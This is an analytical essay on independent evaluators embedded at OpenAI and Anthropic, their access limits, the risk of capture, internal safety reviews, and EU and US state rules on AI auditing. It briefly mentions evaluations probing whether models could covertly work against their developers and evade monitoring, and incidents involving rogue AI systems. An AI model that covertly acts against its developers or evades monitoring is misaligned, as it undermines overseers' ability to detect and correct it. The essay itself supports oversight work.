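OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on what each evaluation needs, evaluators can get access to model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to researchers. The table gives each organisation's task and the main publicly known limits.

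| Evaluator | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months. OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and test its monitoring | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
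| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Mother Jones reports that OpenAI often approves each member of the evaluators' teams. METR sets its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI has agreed to open.

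Apollo's terms on publication are the most detailed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's announcement that it will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if that information supports Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

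Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but early doubts are usually vague. Some testers thought the GPT-4o update "felt" slightly off. A company could not easily have confirmed that impression, and an evaluator would have had to build a new test to establish it independently.

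Who chooses the staff to be interviewed matters for a similar reason. If three of 300 relevant employees know about a problem, evaluators who pick 20 people at random have a 19% chance of speaking to at least one of the three. With 100 interviews, the chance is 71%. If OpenAI draws up the list and the three are not on it, the chance is zero. They could be left off unintentionally, because a helpful manager would naturally list the people who know a system best, and those are often the people who built it.

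OpenAI's critics have focused on this restriction. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a second-hand account of an NPR report, says that evaluators must involve management before a substantive conversation with anyone not on the approved list, and that they can't read internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that unrestricted interviews reveal an evaluator's blind spots. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, said the terms treat evaluators like contractors hired for particular tasks. OpenAI replied that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

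Mowshowitz considers all four organisations good choices. He welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's for METR, but four months is a long time compared with the six days investigators had after the break-in at Hugging Face. Evaluators also have less reason to drop slow tests when their work isn't tied to a launch.

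METR takes no money from OpenAI, but the others' financial ties to the company are less clear. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contract job for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because it might receive another offer.

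### Leaks, numbers and capture

To prevent leaks, AI companies and evaluators have discussed having company employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and barring those evaluators from working at another company at the same time. But employees with doubts are less likely to mention them to an evaluator in front of a colleague, particularly after the dismissals at OpenAI. METR has asked for private interviews. Evaluators are also scarce, and barring them from working for two companies at once would leave fewer available and make each of them more dependent on a single company.

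Evaluators can themselves reduce the risk of leaks. METR (2026) describes controls that let its researchers read records only from models they are authorised to see, and that allow only approved software on its computers. METR still had two security incidents in 2026, according to its *Updates*. Attackers stole a key to public models in the first and probed METR's publicly accessible systems in the second. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

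The shortage of qualified evaluators is a bigger obstacle than money, because few people have the necessary skills and AI companies want to hire them too. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, because reading its internal documents would take up most of their time. He prefers the arrangement to having none, but would treat its findings as those of a pilot. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic and Accenture, which owns the evaluator Faculty, both expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Spread evenly over that period, $1 billion would pay for 400 evaluators at $500,000 a year each.

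Working inside a company can also change an evaluator's loyalties, which is known as capture. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where supervisors place permanent examiners inside large banks. But in 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision before the financial crisis, and his report, based on interviews, described staff who deferred too much to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. The report couldn't establish how often this had changed a finding. Those examiners were public employees whose salaries did not depend on the banks, while embedded AI evaluators have less protection because the company can decline to invite them back.

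Evaluators already feel some of this pressure. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face break-in after feedback from OpenAI. The Indian Express reports that they stood by the findings, but acknowledged that they drafted and redacted the report partly with a wish not to deter companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. That wish is public-spirited, since evaluators who are never invited can't discover anything, but it also favours the company in every close decision.

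More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, have signed a public letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions, which include independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. In late 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce, introduced AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. A shared standard makes it harder for a company to reject one evaluator's terms and hire another that asks for less. But it works only if the main evaluators are willing to turn down work, and a small nonprofit may reasonably think that restricted access is better than none.

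### Reviews inside the companies

Most evaluation still happens inside the companies, so their internal procedures probably affect more decisions than the embedded teams do. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviews its colleagues' arguments about risk. In September 2024, OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee that can delay a release until it meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Directors are less personally attached to a launch than the team that built the model, but they depend on summaries written by staff and can't act on doubts that were left out of earlier documents.

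OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove the danger.

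Writing a safety case means collecting arguments for a conclusion the company already wants. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one of the planes caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

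An AI company could guard against this by paying a second team to write the case against release. Students became less one-sided when they listed the weaknesses of their own case, and a team assigned to argue the opposite side should have even more reason to look for weaknesses. OpenAI describes the embedded assessments as complementing its safety cases, so Apollo and METR may come to take on this role. They would do it better if they saw each safety case before the release decision.

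Some newer rules require a check before a test can start. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused external evaluations of hacking ability and later resumed them under stricter practices. By default, evaluators must run these tests in an isolated environment without internet access and verify the configuration before each evaluation. The rules are meant to contain the models, but they also mean that when time is short, an unfinished check delays the test instead of being skipped. In its guidance for evaluators, OpenAI asks them to report how they tried to draw out a model's abilities, what software they used and how much effort they spent, all of which would help a reader notice a test that stopped early.

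In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked for an anonymous way to report risks, a culture of open criticism, and an end to retaliation and to agreements that silence staff, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. Some of these requests have since become law in California.

### The European code and three state laws

METR's *Notes* includes a reference for AI companies' staff on four sets of rules: the European Union's code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315.

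The European code comes closest to addressing organisational pressure by name. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose rules for the most capable models the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. Companies that sign the code agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test any model that poses serious risks. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few evaluators, companies may be able to use the second exception often.

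The code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including incentives and enough independence for risk assessors to encourage unbiased assessment, anonymous surveys on whether staff feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against workers who report serious risks to the authorities. Together with the minimum of 20 business days for most testing, these provisions address pay, deadlines, deference and retaliation. Companies still choose their own evaluators, however. They can also satisfy much of the section on culture with documents, and the anonymous surveys are useful only if someone outside the safety team sees the answers.

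California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform directors of the reports every quarter. These rules could help an evaluator who knows about a serious danger, but they do little for one who is only uneasy about a borderline score. The protection covers only employees, so outside evaluators such as METR's staff at Anthropic or Apollo's at OpenAI would not seem to qualify.

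SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, which makes gradual drift easier to see. They must also disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It makes an exception for statements about the company's compliance and risk management that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception is fair, since nobody could write honestly about uncertain risks if every mistake were an offence. But it usually also covers statements produced by sincere bias, such as the hypothetical tester's score of 78.

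New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Unlike a launch date, this deadline favours disclosure. The act lets companies choose and pay their evaluators. It does not add whistleblower protections like California's, although New York's general labour law protects some employees who report dangers.

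Illinois goes further on evaluation. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. These companies will no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny by not inviting it. Illinois has until 2028 to decide who will check the auditors. That decision matters because audits were also compulsory in Gujarat, and they were unreliable while factories chose and paid their own auditors.

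### Auditors that companies fund but do not choose

Several proposals would create a profession of AI auditors. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, founded by OpenAI's former policy researcher Miles Brundage, published *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. The levels would stop a company from presenting a week of testing as a full audit, but it could still shop for a lenient auditor at whichever level it chose.

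SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would have had state-approved private organisations certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. Supporters of such schemes argue that private verifiers can keep up with the technology better than a government office. But developers would have chosen their own certifier, and the legal protection would have given them more reason to look for a lenient one, as issuers of securities did with credit rating agencies.

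To remove this incentive, companies would have to pay for evaluation without choosing the evaluator. American accounting partly works this way. Listed companies still hire their own auditors, but since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 they have also had to pay a fee towards the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the audit firms. Neither the companies nor the auditors can choose the inspector or withhold its funding because they dislike a finding.

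In an AI version, developers could pay a levy in proportion to their spending on computing power. A public body would use the money to assign evaluators to companies and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. Random assignment would be difficult because the same handful of qualified organisations would rotate among the same few companies. The public body could begin with the repeated tests, which need fewer people, and let companies keep choosing their own evaluators for the rest. It would also need legal power to demand access, because otherwise a developer could pay the levy and still keep the evaluators out.

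Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a company's model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the company's information is insufficient or there are signs of serious risk. The company does not choose these experts. Because the Commission can use this power only in such cases, it works more like an investigation than an annual audit.

The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists* describes an open letter calling for an international body that would set containment standards for AI systems capable of hacking and keep a registry of significant incidents. The registry would eventually become public. If it were complete, researchers could compare it with what companies publish, much as they can with the FDA's list of drug trials. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, replied that the AI Act is already sufficient for the risks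 from rogue AI systems. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who did not sign, attributes the recent incidents to engineering failures. A registry would be useful even if he is right, because engineers in other industries rely on records of past failures to prevent new ones.
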